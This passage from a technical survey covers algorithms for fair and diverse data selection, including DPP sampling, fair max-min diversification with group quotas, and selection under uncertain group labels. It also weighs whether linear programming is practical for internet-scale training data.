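where $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of the sample. For two equal groups this is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 (1 if measured in bits), yet they report an optimum of 2, and an optimum of 4 for four groups. Both numbers equal $e$ raised to the entropy, which one can read as an effective number of groups, so the published values are probably on that scale. It is forgiving near the top. A split of 60 to 40 scores 1.96 and a split of 80 to 20 scores 1.65, so a visible imbalance can look like a small loss.

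### What the 2018 version adds

*Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) extended the 2016 workshop paper. Its introduction cites Kay's audit of image search, which the 2016 paper does not cite. This is further evidence that the audits and the algorithms had partly separate origins.

The first result in the 2018 paper justifies the sampler. Discarding the invalid sets and rescaling the other probabilities stays closer to the original process than any other way of choosing sets at random with the right group counts. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.

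Drawing from this distribution exactly is #P-hard, a class of problems at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete puzzle. The known exact method takes time that grows as N to a power that depends on p. Celis and colleagues therefore propose a faster approximation:

1. Pick any group that still has places to fill.
2. Choose one of its items at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of its arrow.
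3. For every other item, remove the part of its arrow that points in the chosen direction, and repeat.

After step 3, an item similar to the chosen one has only a short arrow left, so it is unlikely to be selected. The amount of computation is proportional to N times K times the number of features. Every sample meets the counts exactly.

They also prove a limit on how far the approximation can stray. Let $K_g$ be the number of items required from group $g$. No set appears with more than

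$$K_1! \, K_2! \cdots K_p! \; \beta^{2K}$$

times its correct probability, where $\beta$ is at least 1 and is close to 1 if every group is nearly as varied as the whole pool. The bound is very loose. With 20 items from each of two groups, the factorials alone multiply to about $6 \times 10^{36}$. The case for using the method therefore depends on how it performs on data.

Another theorem describes when requiring fixed group counts reduces diversity very little. If each group's features vary in only as many independent directions as the group has places in the sample, one more item from the same group adds almost no volume. The unrestricted sampler then meets the counts nearly every time. But the theorem requires an extreme drop in variation. For the unrestricted sampler to meet the counts at least 90% of the time when choosing 40 images with 128 features, 20 from each of two groups, the variation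 within each group would have to be more than 50,000 times smaller in the 21st direction than in the 20th. Photographs are unlikely to meet this condition, so the theorem cannot explain why the counts reduced diversity so little in the experiments.

Celis and colleagues repeated the test on skewed pools with 200 draws of 40 images, 128 types of patch and the fast sampler. The sampler with counts reached about the same volume as the unrestricted one, whereas in 2016 it had fallen significantly short. Both the features and the sampling algorithm had changed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Celis and colleagues also tried the method on Adult, a set of US census records, and again report a marked improvement in balance without much loss of volume.

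### Keeping every pair apart

Fair max-min diversification, introduced by Moumoulidou and colleagues, asks for exactly $K_g$ items from each group $g$, chosen so that the smallest distance between any two of them is as large as possible. Deciding whether any valid selection has a smallest distance of at least $\delta$ is NP-complete, even when there is only one group. If we must choose $K$ items from that group and we draw a line between every two items closer than $\delta$, the question becomes whether some $K$ items have no lines between them. This is the independent set problem, which is well known to be hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than half the best possible smallest distance.

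When items aren't divided into groups, a simple method finds K items whose smallest pairwise distance is at least half the largest possible. It starts with any item and repeatedly adds the item whose nearest chosen item is farthest away. Let $\ell$ be the smallest distance between two items in the best possible set. Each chosen item is closer than $\ell/2$ to at most one member of the best set, because two members that close to the same item would be less than $\ell$ apart. So while fewer than K items have been chosen, at least one member of the best set is at least $\ell/2$ from all of them, and the next item added is at least that far away.

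Adding group quotas carelessly breaks this guarantee. Suppose black items lie on a line at 0, 5 and 9, a white item lies at 0.1, and we need two black items and one white. If the farthest-first method starts with a black item, it always takes the one at 0 and another black item. It must then take the white item at 0.1, so the smallest distance is 0.1. The best selection is 0.1, 5 and 9, with a smallest distance of 4.

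Moumoulidou and colleagues' algorithm for two groups first picks K items by the farthest-first method, ignoring groups. If one group has too few items, the algorithm adds the missing number from that group, each time choosing the item farthest from the group's members already selected. For each item added, it then removes the nearest selected item of the other group. In the example, it starts with 0, 5 and 9, adds the white item at 0.1 and removes the black one at 0, which gives the best selection.

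The chosen items are guaranteed to be at least $\ell/4$ apart, where $\ell$ is now the best distance that the group counts allow. Before any removal, the chosen members of the over-full group are at least $\ell/2$ apart. Two of them cannot both be closer than $\ell/4$ to the same new item, so removing the nearest one leaves the others at least $\ell/4$ from that item.

With three or more groups, swapping between two groups no longer works. Moumoulidou and colleagues gather nearby items into clusters, allow at most one choice from each cluster, and use a network-flow calculation to fill every group's count. For $p$ groups, this guarantees $1/(3p-1)$ of the best distance, which is 1/8 for three groups and 1/29 for ten. Trying every combination from a reduced pool guarantees a fifth for any number of groups, but they estimate that this is practical only up to a K of about 10 when N is 10,000.

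### From thousands of items to millions

These algorithms need repeated access to the whole pool. *Streaming Algorithms for Diversity Maximization with Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Fabbri and Mathioudakis, 2022) gives versions that read each item once. The algorithm keeps a range of guesses for the best distance. For each guess, it keeps a few small candidate sets, and it adds an arriving item to a set with room if the item is at least the guessed distance from everything in that set. After the last item, it adjusts the group counts. The result is guaranteed to reach slightly under 1/4 of the best distance for two groups, and slightly under $1/(3p+2)$ for $p > 2$ groups.

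Wang and colleagues found no available code for the 2020 algorithms, so they wrote their own and compared all the methods on four real datasets: 48,842 census records (Adult), 202,599 pictures of faces (CelebA), 122,448 song lyrics, and 2,426,116 records from the 1990 American census. They also used synthetic sets of 1,000 to 10 million points. When choosing 20 people from 14 combinations of sex and age in the large census set, the streaming method held 1,276 records in memory, about 0.05% of the total. The smallest distance between any two people it chose was 19, compared with 5 for the flow method and 35 for the farthest-first method, which ignored the groups. Since farthest-first reaches at least half of the optimum, the optimum is at most 70, so the streaming method achieved at least 27% of it. The theory guaranteed only 2% for 14 groups, so worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to how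 these methods rank in practice.

Wang, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Min Diversification with Fairness Constraints*, used an integer program to solve the problem exactly for samples of 1,000 items. This method did not finish within a day on the full datasets, so for those they first shrank the pool to at most K well-spread items per group, then solved an integer program on that smaller pool. This guarantees a minimum distance between chosen items of slightly under a fifth of the best possible, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with K. The results for choosing 50 people from the 14 groups of the large census set are below.

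| Method | Smallest distance | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters and flow, 2020 | 3.4 | 29 minutes |
| Streaming, 2022 | 11.1 | 3 minutes |
| Integer program on a reduced pool, 2023 | 15.0 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

The 2023 method had a small advantage because its floors and ceilings let each group differ from its proportional share by up to 20%, while the other methods had to meet exact counts.

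The exact solutions also show, without approximation error, how much the group limits reduce variety. When choosing 10 items from 1,000, the limits reduced the smallest distance by less than 2% for the faces, by 3% for the large census set and not at all for a set of tweets. In Adult, limits on sex did not reduce it, but limits on race reduced it by 14%, and limits on the ten combinations of sex and race reduced it by 41%. Every group had to get at least one place, so with ten groups and ten places, the selection had to include exactly one person from each group. White people are 87% of the records in Adult, so some of the other groups must have had very few members in a sample of 1,000. As in the skewed image pools of Celis and colleagues, the loss of variety was large where a small group offered little choice.

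Looser counts allow a much better guarantee. Addanki, McGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Approximation and Scalability for Fair Max-Min Diversification*, start from a guess $\gamma$ for the best distance and give each item a number $x_i \ge 0$, a fractional version of the yes-or-no choice. The numbers in group $g$ must add up to at least $K_g$, and the numbers for items within a distance of $\gamma/2$ of any given item must add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, a problem with fractional variables and limits on weighted sums.

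To round the fractions, the algorithm puts the items in a random order that tends to put items with larger $x_i$ first, and keeps an item if it comes before all the others within $\gamma/2$ of it. The chance of keeping item $i$ is $x_i$ divided by the sum of the fractions for all items within $\gamma/2$ of it, including itself. That sum is at most 1, so the chance is at least $x_i$, and each group gets at least $K_g$ places on average. Any two chosen items are at least $\gamma/2$ apart, which is the best guarantee possible.

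A single draw can still leave a group short, so Addanki and colleagues give a second version that guarantees a sixth of the best distance and, with high probability, gives every group nearly its full count. It works only for large counts. With two groups, each count must be at least 416 to get at least 90% of the required number from each, so this version suits training samples better than pages of results. For exact counts, they raised the earlier guarantee from $1/(3p-1)$ to $1/(p+1)$.

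Writing out the linear program takes a table that grows with the square of N. *Faster Algorithms for Fair Max-Min Diversification in R^d* (Kurkure, Shamo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the table by solving the program approximately, with a tree that quickly adds up the numbers in any region of space. The paper's motivating example is a court that wants jurors from neighbourhoods that are far apart. Without required counts for each group, most of the people selected from a simulated population of Illinois were White. The largest version of that population had 4,110,608 people, and the method made its selections from datasets of millions within about a minute. The group counts were slightly off. In the worst case with the default settings, a selection of 80 that should have held 16 people from each of five racial groups had an average of 1.4 too few African Americans.

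The speed depends on having few features. The datasets of Kurkure and colleagues had between two and eight, while models for matching images with text describe a picture with hundreds. In 2023, Wang and colleagues saw a related problem with faces described by 25,088 features. Distances between different pairs of faces were hard to tell apart, and their method no longer outperformed some simpler ones.

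The selections in all these tests were also small, usually between 10 and 100 items. The farthest-first method, which most of the other methods use as a first step, makes about N times K comparisons to choose K items from N. That is 121 million comparisons to choose 50 people from the large census set, but $10^{17}$ to choose 100 million images from a billion.

### A guarantee that does not shrink with the number of groups

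Until 2026, every fast method that met the counts exactly for any K had a guarantee that weakened as groups were added. This is because, within a cluster, an item from one group may be close to an item from a second, which is close to one from a third, and so on through all p groups. The widest cluster therefore grows with p, and choosing one item from each cluster leaves more of the space unused.

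Two papers removed this dependence by gradually improving a selection. *Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (Mahabadi, Narayanan and Sivashankar, September 2026) guarantees a sixth of the best distance for any fixed number of groups. It also covers people who belong to several groups, with a minimum and maximum count for each group. *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues, October 2026) guarantees a quarter of the best distance for separate groups with exact counts, and half when there are two groups. Both papers present their guarantee as the first of its kind. The October paper does not cite the September one, but an early version of it had been submitted to a 2026 conference, so the two teams probably worked independently.

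| Method | Two groups | Five groups | Group counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moumoulidou and colleagues, 2020 | 1/4 | 1/14 | Exact |
| Addanki and colleagues, 2022 | 1/3 | 1/6 | Exact |
| Addanki and colleagues, 2022, linear program | 1/2 | 1/2 | Right on average |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022, streaming | just under 1/4 | just under 1/17 | Exact |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023, practical only for small K | just under 1/5 | just under 1/5 | Floors and ceilings |
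| Kurkure and colleagues, 2024 | just under 1/2 | just under 1/2 | Nearly right on average |
| Mahabadi and colleagues, 2026 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Exact |
| Ansari and colleagues, 2026 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Exact |

The October algorithm starts with a selection that has the right number of items from each group, with members of the same group well separated. Items from different groups may still be too close, and the algorithm removes these conflicts one by one. If a chosen man is too close to a chosen woman, the algorithm looks for another man to replace him. The new man may be too close to a different woman, so she must be replaced too, and so on. The algorithm accepts such a chain of exchanges only if, at the end, every group has its full count and there are no new conflicts. Each accepted chain leaves at least one fewer item in conflict, so at most K chains are needed.

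The difficult part is proving that a short chain always exists. Ansari and colleagues compare the current selection with the best one, whose members are so far apart that no currently chosen item can conflict with two of them. Swapping in the entire best selection would therefore always be a valid exchange, but the algorithm does not know the best selection. They then show that some small part of it, with at most $(2p+1)^p - 1$ items, works equally well. This bound does not depend on N or K.

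For three groups, that limit is 342 items, and the algorithm finds the exchange by trying every set of items up to that size. The running time is polynomial in N, but the exponent is in the hundreds, so the algorithm is far too slow even for a pool of 1,000. Mahabadi and colleagues show that four items are enough for three groups under their weaker guarantee. They also keep the exponent of N fixed, although the running time still rises extremely fast with the number of groups.

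The method for two groups avoids this search. If some unused man is far enough from everyone who remains in the selection, he replaces the man in conflict. Otherwise the algorithm collects extra women who are far enough from the selection and from one another, until no more can be added. A counting argument guarantees that some man is then far enough from all the other chosen men and conflicts with no more women, chosen or extra, than the algorithm has collected. He joins the selection, the chosen women who conflict with him leave, and extra women who do not conflict with him take their places. The method needs only distance checks. It guarantees half the best distance with exact counts, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. Ansari and colleagues report no tests on data, and they leave open whether the same guarantee is possible for three or more groups.

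## What happens when group membership is uncertain?

The methods in the last two sections need a label giving each item's group. Job applicants may supply that label, but a photograph from the web comes without one, and legal barriers can keep lenders and employers from asking. Someone then has to guess the group. American lenders and health insurers estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes, which is the main example in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021). For images, the usual tool is a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each picture.

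### How good the guesses are

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned web images for training image-text models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the gender and race of nearly 200 million people in it. Three vision-language models first labelled samples of several million people. The team then trained a gender classifier and a race classifier on pictures where the models agreed, and ran both on the whole collection. The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of test pictures, and the race classifier, which had seven categories and "unclear", was right on 87.4%. The test pictures also came from the set where the models agreed, which leaves out most ambiguous cases. On two outside datasets, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%.

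Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 between the people and the race classifier and 0.65 between the two people. The two people disagreed with each other almost as much as they disagreed with the classifier, so a better classifier could remove only part of the uncertainty about race.

Error rates also differ between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers found error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women and near-perfect accuracy for lighter-skinned men, according to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), two common gender classifiers still labelled only 32.5% to 58.5% of computer-generated faces of Black women correctly, roughly chance level, while a third, FairFace, labelled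 at least 95.5% correctly.

Newer general-purpose models classify gender well but can fail badly on skin tone. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), all four models tested were right about gender at least 95% of the time. On the second-darkest of six skin types, Phi was right 0% of the time, Qwen 5%, Gemma 37% and Gemini 96%, even though an answer one type away counted as correct.

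### How equal counts can make a page less equal

Suppose a pool contains 400 photographs of women and 600 of men, and their scores are unrelated to gender. The 100 highest-scoring photographs then include about 40 of women. The designer wants 50, but has only labels from a classifier that mistakes 10% of the women for men and 40% of the men for women.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "woman" | 360 | 240 | 600 |
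| Labelled "man" | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The designer requires 50 photographs with each label. Of the 50 labelled "woman", 60% show women, which makes 30. Of the 50 labelled "man", 10% show women, which makes 5. The page now has 35 women, fewer than it had without the rule. The original page had 60 photographs labelled "woman", so the rule replaced ten of them with ten labelled "man", which removed six women and added one.

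Errors in the other direction produce the opposite result. If the pool is half women and the classifier mislabels 30% of the women as men and 1% of the men as women, a page chosen by score alone is already balanced. Requiring 50 people with each label gives about 61 women out of 100. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that fairness with respect to the most likely group does not imply fairness with respect to the true one.

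Ghosh and colleagues took ranked lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians, and used real tools to guess each person's gender and race from names or faces. They then gave the guesses to one of LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms, with proportional targets. For comparison, they also ran the algorithm with self-reported gender and crowd workers' perceptions of race.

Among the chess players, one tool labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. Places meant for Hispanic men went to others, and Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share of the list than in the original ranking. Among the founders, all five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian. The equestrian rankings came closer to those produced with correct labels. A handful of errors decided several of these results, so they are weak evidence of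 how often such harm occurs, but they show that a fairness step can leave a small group worse off. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use guessed labels in fair ranking unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

### Counting probabilities instead of labels

A label discards information, because a photograph that is 51% likely to show a woman gets the same label as one that is 99% likely. Mehrotra and Celis use the probabilities instead. Let $q_{ig}$ be the probability that item $i$ belongs to group $g$, given everything known about the item. Each item's probabilities add up to 1 across the groups. The expected number of items from group $g$ in a selection is the sum of $q_{ig}$ over the chosen items.

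In the example, a photograph labelled "woman" has a probability of 0.6 of showing a woman, and one labelled "man" has a probability of 0.1. A page with 80 photographs labelled "woman" and 20 labelled "man" has an expected $80 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.1 = 50$ women, so it is balanced on average, although the designer cannot tell which photographs show women.

Mehrotra and Celis apply the floors and ceilings to these expected counts:

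$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i = K, \quad L_g - \delta K \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_{ig} x_i \le U_g + \delta K, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The small number $\delta$ loosens every limit. Without it, the program could rule out the best selection under the true labels, which might contain exactly 50 women but have an expected count of 47.

The probability that an item belongs to a group must depend on the item's score. In the bell-curve example from the first section, the smaller group averages half a point less, and at the cut-off for the top hundredth, 0.29% of the smaller group and 1.18% of the larger group pass. If 80% of the items with the smaller group's label really belong to it, then $0.8 \times 0.29\% = 0.23\%$ of the items with that label are true members that pass, and $0.2 \times 1.18\% = 0.24\%$ are members of the larger group that pass.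 So the label is right for only about half of the items that pass, compared with 80% in the whole pool. Mehrotra and Celis therefore reject a simpler model, common in earlier work on classification, that gives every item with the same label the same probability.

### Why an exact answer is hard to find

When each item belongs to one known group, a single pass down the sorted list finds the best selection. If only the probabilities of membership are known, just deciding whether any selection meets the limits is NP-hard, even with only two groups. Mehrotra and Celis prove this using subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target.

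Subset sum is the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, such as 14 from the list 3, 6, 8 and 13. To turn this example into a selection problem with uncertain group membership, let four items belong to group A with probabilities 3/14, 6/14, 8/14 and 13/14, and otherwise to group B. Four more items certainly belong to B. Four of the eight items must be selected, with an expected count of at most 1 from A and at most 3 from B. The two expected counts always add up to 4, so both limits must be met exactly. The selected items' probabilities of belonging to A must therefore add up to 1, which means that the corresponding numbers add up to 14. Here 6 and 8 work, together with two of the items that are certain to be in B. Any fast method for the selection problem would also solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and no one knows a method that does.

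With three or more groups, even getting arbitrarily close to the best total score is hard. With many overlapping attributes, it remains hard to find a selection that breaks each limit by no more than a fixed number of items.

### Rounding a fractional solution

The hard cases depend on meeting a total exactly, so Mehrotra and Celis allow an error of a few items. They first let each $x_i$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program solvable in polynomial time. They then pick a corner solution and round every fraction up to 1.

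A corner solution has at most p items with fractional values, where p is the number of groups. The allowed solutions form a many-sided solid with one dimension for each of the N items, and the best total occurs at one of its corners. At a corner, at least N independent limits hold exactly. Each group contributes at most one of these, its floor or its ceiling, and the requirement to choose K items contributes one more. The others must be limits of the form $x_i = 0$ or $x_i = 1$, so at most $p + 1$ items have fractional values. This bound drops to p because each item's group probabilities add up to 1. If the limits for all p groups hold exactly, adding them together gives the requirement to choose K items, so that requirement is not an independent limit.

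A small example reaches this maximum. Suppose we must choose two of three photographs, and the expected number from each of two groups can be at most one. Photograph A certainly belongs to the first group and B to the second, and each scores 1. Photograph C is equally likely to belong to either group and scores 2. The linear program selects all of C and half each of A and B, for a total score of 3. Rounding up selects all three photographs and raises the score to 4, but that is one photograph more than allowed, and each group's expected count rises to 1.5.

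In general, rounding up adds at most p items. With limits on several attributes at once, the maximum is the total number of groups, minus the number of attributes, plus one. Limits on two genders and seven racial categories could therefore add as many as eight items, which is a minor problem on a page with 100 places and negligible in a training set.

### What the theorem guarantees

Mehrotra and Celis prove that, with probability at least

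$$1 - 4p\,e^{-\delta^2 K/3},$$

the rounded selection has three properties:

1. Its total score is at least as high as that of the best selection under the true labels.
2. It contains at most p items more than K.
3. It breaks each floor or ceiling by at most $p + 2\delta K$ items.

The total score can match or beat that of the best selection because the loosened limits almost always permit that selection, and rounding up only adds to the score. The error term contains $\delta K$ twice, once for the loosened limits and once for the difference between a group's expected count and its actual count.

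The designer has to choose $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ reduces the error but also the probability that the guarantee holds. For two groups and a 95% probability, solving $8e^{-\delta^2 K/3} = 0.05$ gives these figures.

| Items chosen (K) | $\delta$ | Possible error for each group | Error as a share of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 80 items | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 782 items | 7.8% |
| 100 million | 0.00039 | about 78,000 items | 0.08% |

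The theorem gives a strong guarantee only at the scale of training data. For a page of 100 photographs, it guarantees nothing, because it allows a shortfall of 80 from a floor of 50. For 10,000 items, a floor of 5,000 guarantees at least 4,218.

The bound is also looser than it needs to be. If each of 100 photographs has an even chance of showing a woman, the number of women has a standard deviation of 5, and 95% of such pages have between 40 and 60. The error is therefore about 10 rather than 80. Some error is unavoidable, however, because nobody knows the true groups. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) prove a lower limit on this error in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*. For a ceiling of 50 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives an overshoot of about six items that no method can always avoid, regardless of computing power. As a share of the ceiling, this overshoot is inversely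 proportional to the square root of the ceiling.

### The experiments

In each of four tests, Mehrotra and Celis chose 100 items from a pool of 500 to 2,000. They compared their own method with top-K selection and with methods that give each item its most likely label and treat that label as correct.

Their fairness score compares each group's share of the selection with its target share. If $s_g$ is the share and $t_g$ the target, the score is

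$$1 - \min_g t_g \times \max_{g,h}\left(\frac{s_g}{t_g} - \frac{s_h}{t_h}\right).$$

When the targets are equal, as in three of the four tests, the score is 1 minus the gap between the largest and smallest group shares. A page with 60 men and 40 women scores 0.80, an even split scores 1, and a page with only one group scores 0. The table gives average scores under the strictest limits.

| Test | Pool | Top-K selection | Limits on most likely labels | Limits on expected counts |
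|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, unequal label errors | 500 | 0.81 | below 0.70 | above 0.92 |
| Synthetic data, biased scores, random labels | 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.82 to 0.87 | above 0.94 |
| Surnames as a clue to race | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Image search | 500 | 0.48 | at most 0.79 | 0.86 |

In the first test, as in the photograph example above, the minority made up 40% of the pool, and about 40% of the minority labels and 10% of the majority labels were wrong. The example's arithmetic predicts a score of 0.80 without limits and 0.70 with limits on the labels. Limits on expected counts make the selection exactly even on average, but the actual number of women varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, which lowers the predicted score to about 0.93. The measured scores are close to all three predictions, so chance explains almost all of the gap between the expected-count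 method's score and 1 in this test.

In the second test, Black candidates were 37% of the pool and had unfairly low scores, and the target was proportional. Mehrotra and Celis flipped each candidate's recorded race with a probability that rose from 0 to one half, at which point the record carried no information about race. Their method still scored above 0.94, because it estimated each candidate's probability of being Black from their score, using 20 score bins. But two candidates with the same score get the same probability, so the method can raise the expected number of Black candidates only by choosing people with lower scores, which doesn't help the strongest Black candidates.

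The surname test used the 2010 US census, which lists how many people with each surname belong to each racial group. Mehrotra and Celis drew 1,000 surnames, drew a race for each one from the census proportions, and then drew an income from the distribution for that race to use as the score. The target was 25 people from each of four groups. Average family income was about $118,000 for Asian families, $100,000 for White families and $71,000 for Black and Hispanic families, and top-K selection gave some groups only about 7 places. The methods lost up to a third of the total score by taking more people from those groups to reach equal shares. Mehrotra and Celis expect a smaller loss where the groups' scores differ less.

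For image search, Mehrotra and Celis used the first 100 Google results from December 2019 for each of 96 occupations. In 41 occupations, at least 80% of the images showed one gender. The aim was to select equal numbers of images that fit the stereotype, such as a male plumber, and images that go against it. A score of 0.48 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, and 0.86 to about 57 to 43. A face detector found no face in 23% of the images with a gender label, so those images were excluded. Mehrotra and Celis also set the classifier's probabilities using human labels for the same images that the test drew on, and a search engine would not have those labels for new images.

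The code in these tests chose items randomly according to the fractions, which keeps the page at 100 items. Rounding up gave similar results. None of the tests covered pools of millions of items, where the computation needed to solve a linear program also matters.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The theorem requires calibrated probabilities. Of the photographs given a 0.7 probability of showing a woman, 70% must show women. Real tools are often miscalibrated. Mehrotra and Vishnoi used the same image collection and found that more than 75% of the images given a probability between 25% and 50% of showing a man did show one. For the chess players, they estimated the probability that a player was a non-White man by multiplying the name's probability of being male by its probability of being non-White. Only 31% of the players with an estimate above 75% were non-White men.

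Even so, probabilities did better than labels. Mehrotra and Vishnoi extended the method to ranked lists by capping expected counts at every length of the list, and tested it by choosing 25 items from 500. For images, their method scored about 0.81 on a position-weighted version of the fairness score, compared with at most 0.77 for methods that treated the labels as correct. For the chess players, the scores were 0.67 and 0.61. The 2021 method did worst among the fair methods in both tests, scoring at most 0.70 and 0.53, because it limits only the total for the page and lets one group fill the top places. The newer method is therefore the better choice for ranked results.

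A classifier can be calibrated for a whole collection and miscalibrated for a single query. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, address this when estimating each group's share of a results list. Their starting point is a standard correction. If a classifier labels a share $c$ of the items "woman", and does so for a proportion $a$ of the women and $b$ of the men, then

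$$\text{true share of women} = \frac{c - b}{a - b}.$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.6, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.4, which gives the correct 0.4. But the error rates for pictures of surgeons may differ from those for pictures in general. Jaenich and colleagues run the same query on a separate collection with known labels and measure the error rates on the results.

The correction was tested on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles and 97 queries, using 10,000 labelled articles. The best method combined the query-specific data with a more elaborate model of the classifier's probabilities. It estimated fairness more accurately than counting labels when an attribute had many groups, but with only two groups the improvement was not statistically significant. Because the method estimates how many members of a group are on a page, not which items they are, it is more useful for auditing a selection than for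 making one.

The other assumption is that errors are independent, but recent evidence on race suggests they are not. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) traces correlated errors in guessed race to geography and social class. These errors shrink the measured gaps between groups, even when the guesses are accurate overall. A method that guesses race from addresses will tend to make the same mistake about many neighbours, and the same could happen in image collections with pictures from one photo shoot.

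Correlation matters because independent errors largely cancel. If 100 photographs each have an independent, even chance of showing a woman, the number of women has a standard deviation of 5. If the photographs come in ten batches of ten, and everyone in a batch has the same gender, the standard deviation rises to about 16. A page with 20 women and 80 men would then be unremarkable, even though the expected number of women is 50.

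Other researchers avoid precise probabilities altogether. *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (2024), which concerns the related task of sorting items into balanced clusters, specifies a range of possible memberships and protects against all of them. It criticises an earlier approach, *Probabilistic Fair Clustering* (Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues, 2020), for assuming known probabilities and guaranteeing balance only on average. Ghosh and colleagues also consider balance on average too weak for high-stakes uses such as hiring, since each applicant goes through only one selection. Another approach, in *Fairness in Ranking* (2024), is to add random noise to a ranking, which can improve the balance on attributes that nobody recorded.

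In practice, probabilities of group membership are used more widely for measurement than for selection. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a production system that counts each person fractionally towards every racial group, in proportion to probabilities from surname and address. Girrbach and colleagues gave each person in LAION-400M a single label. When they tried leaving out uncertain cases by keeping only the race labels in which the classifier was most confident, the share of people labelled White rose.

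For a training set, calibration of the group probabilities matters far more than random variation. If the probabilities are 5 percentage points too high for one group, a selection of 10,000 items expected to include 5,000 from that group will include about 4,500. Independent errors would usually shift the count by less than 100. In a selection of 100 million, random variation is negligible as a share of the total, but miscalibration still leaves the group 5 points short, or 5 million items.

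## Is linear programming really impractical at internet scale?

The guarantee that Mehrotra and Celis prove for their linear program (LP) becomes strong only when the selection is as large as a training set. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues doubt that the LP can be solved at that size, writing that some data balancing algorithms, such as Mehrotra and Celis's, "even solve LPs, making them prohibitive for Internet-scale multimodal data".

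They give no figures for this. Their appendix compares their own algorithm with five others on two datasets of fewer than 50,000 records, but it doesn't include the method of Mehrotra and Celis or any LP timings. Mehrotra and Celis offer no evidence on scale either. They solved the LP with CVXPY, a Python tool for writing down optimisation problems, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, but their largest pool had 2,000 items, and a billion items is 500,000 times as many.

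### Two separate obstacles

Exact yes-or-no selection is NP-hard when group membership is uncertain. Rounding a fractional solution avoids this problem but selects a few extra items. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite the hardness result and likewise allow fractional values, letting each example's weight range from 0 to 1. Hardness therefore cannot explain why one method is practical and the other prohibitive.

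The size of the LP is a separate matter because it grows with the pool. Mehrotra and Celis prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but that doesn't make it practical for a billion items. A polynomial-time algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of N, for example, would need on the order of $10^{27}$ steps.

### How big is the table?

With four groups, the LP needs five numbers for each item: four probabilities of group membership and a utility. At eight bytes per number, a billion items take 40 GB before a solver starts, which a large server can hold in memory.

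Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also want to remove association bias, such as a tendency for pilots in the data to be men. An LP can express this too. Let $s_{ig}$ be 1 if item $i$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 if not, let $y_{ir}$ be 1 if the item has label $r$, such as "pilot", and let $\pi_g$ be the group's target share. The condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_{ig} - \pi_g)\, y_{ir}\, x_i \approx 0.$$

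If the target share of women is 50%, each woman chosen adds 0.5 to the sum and every other pilot chosen subtracts 0.5. The sum is zero when half of the chosen pilots are women. The condition is linear because each choice $x_i$ is multiplied by a known number.

Two groups and 100 labels give 200 such sums, and the two groups' overall shares add two more. A table with all 202 numbers for each of a billion items takes about 1.6 TB, more than most servers can hold in memory.

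Nobody needs to store the table in that form, however. The numbers for each item follow from 102 yes-or-no answers, two about groups and 100 about labels. These answers fit in 13 bytes per item, or 13 GB for a billion items, and a program can recompute the rest when it needs them. At the 224 by 224 pixels that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use, an uncompressed picture takes about 150 KB, so a billion take 150 TB, and a team that can train on that much data can also read through the table.

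### What a general-purpose solver does with it

A general-purpose solver has to work for any table, so it loads the whole table and adds its own working data. The input file alone can be very large. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that a problem with about 500 million non-zero coefficients took 63 GB in MPS, a standard file format for LPs, or roughly 126 bytes per coefficient. At that rate, the four-group LP, with four probabilities and a place in the total count for each item, would need a file of about 630 GB.

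The simplex method, the oldest standard approach, moves from one corner of the set of allowed solutions to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Each move raises at most one item to its final value of 1. Starting from an empty selection, it therefore needs about 100 million moves to choose 100 million items, and the textbook version scans the whole table before each move. Starting from a good guess, such as the top-K selection, avoids many of these moves.

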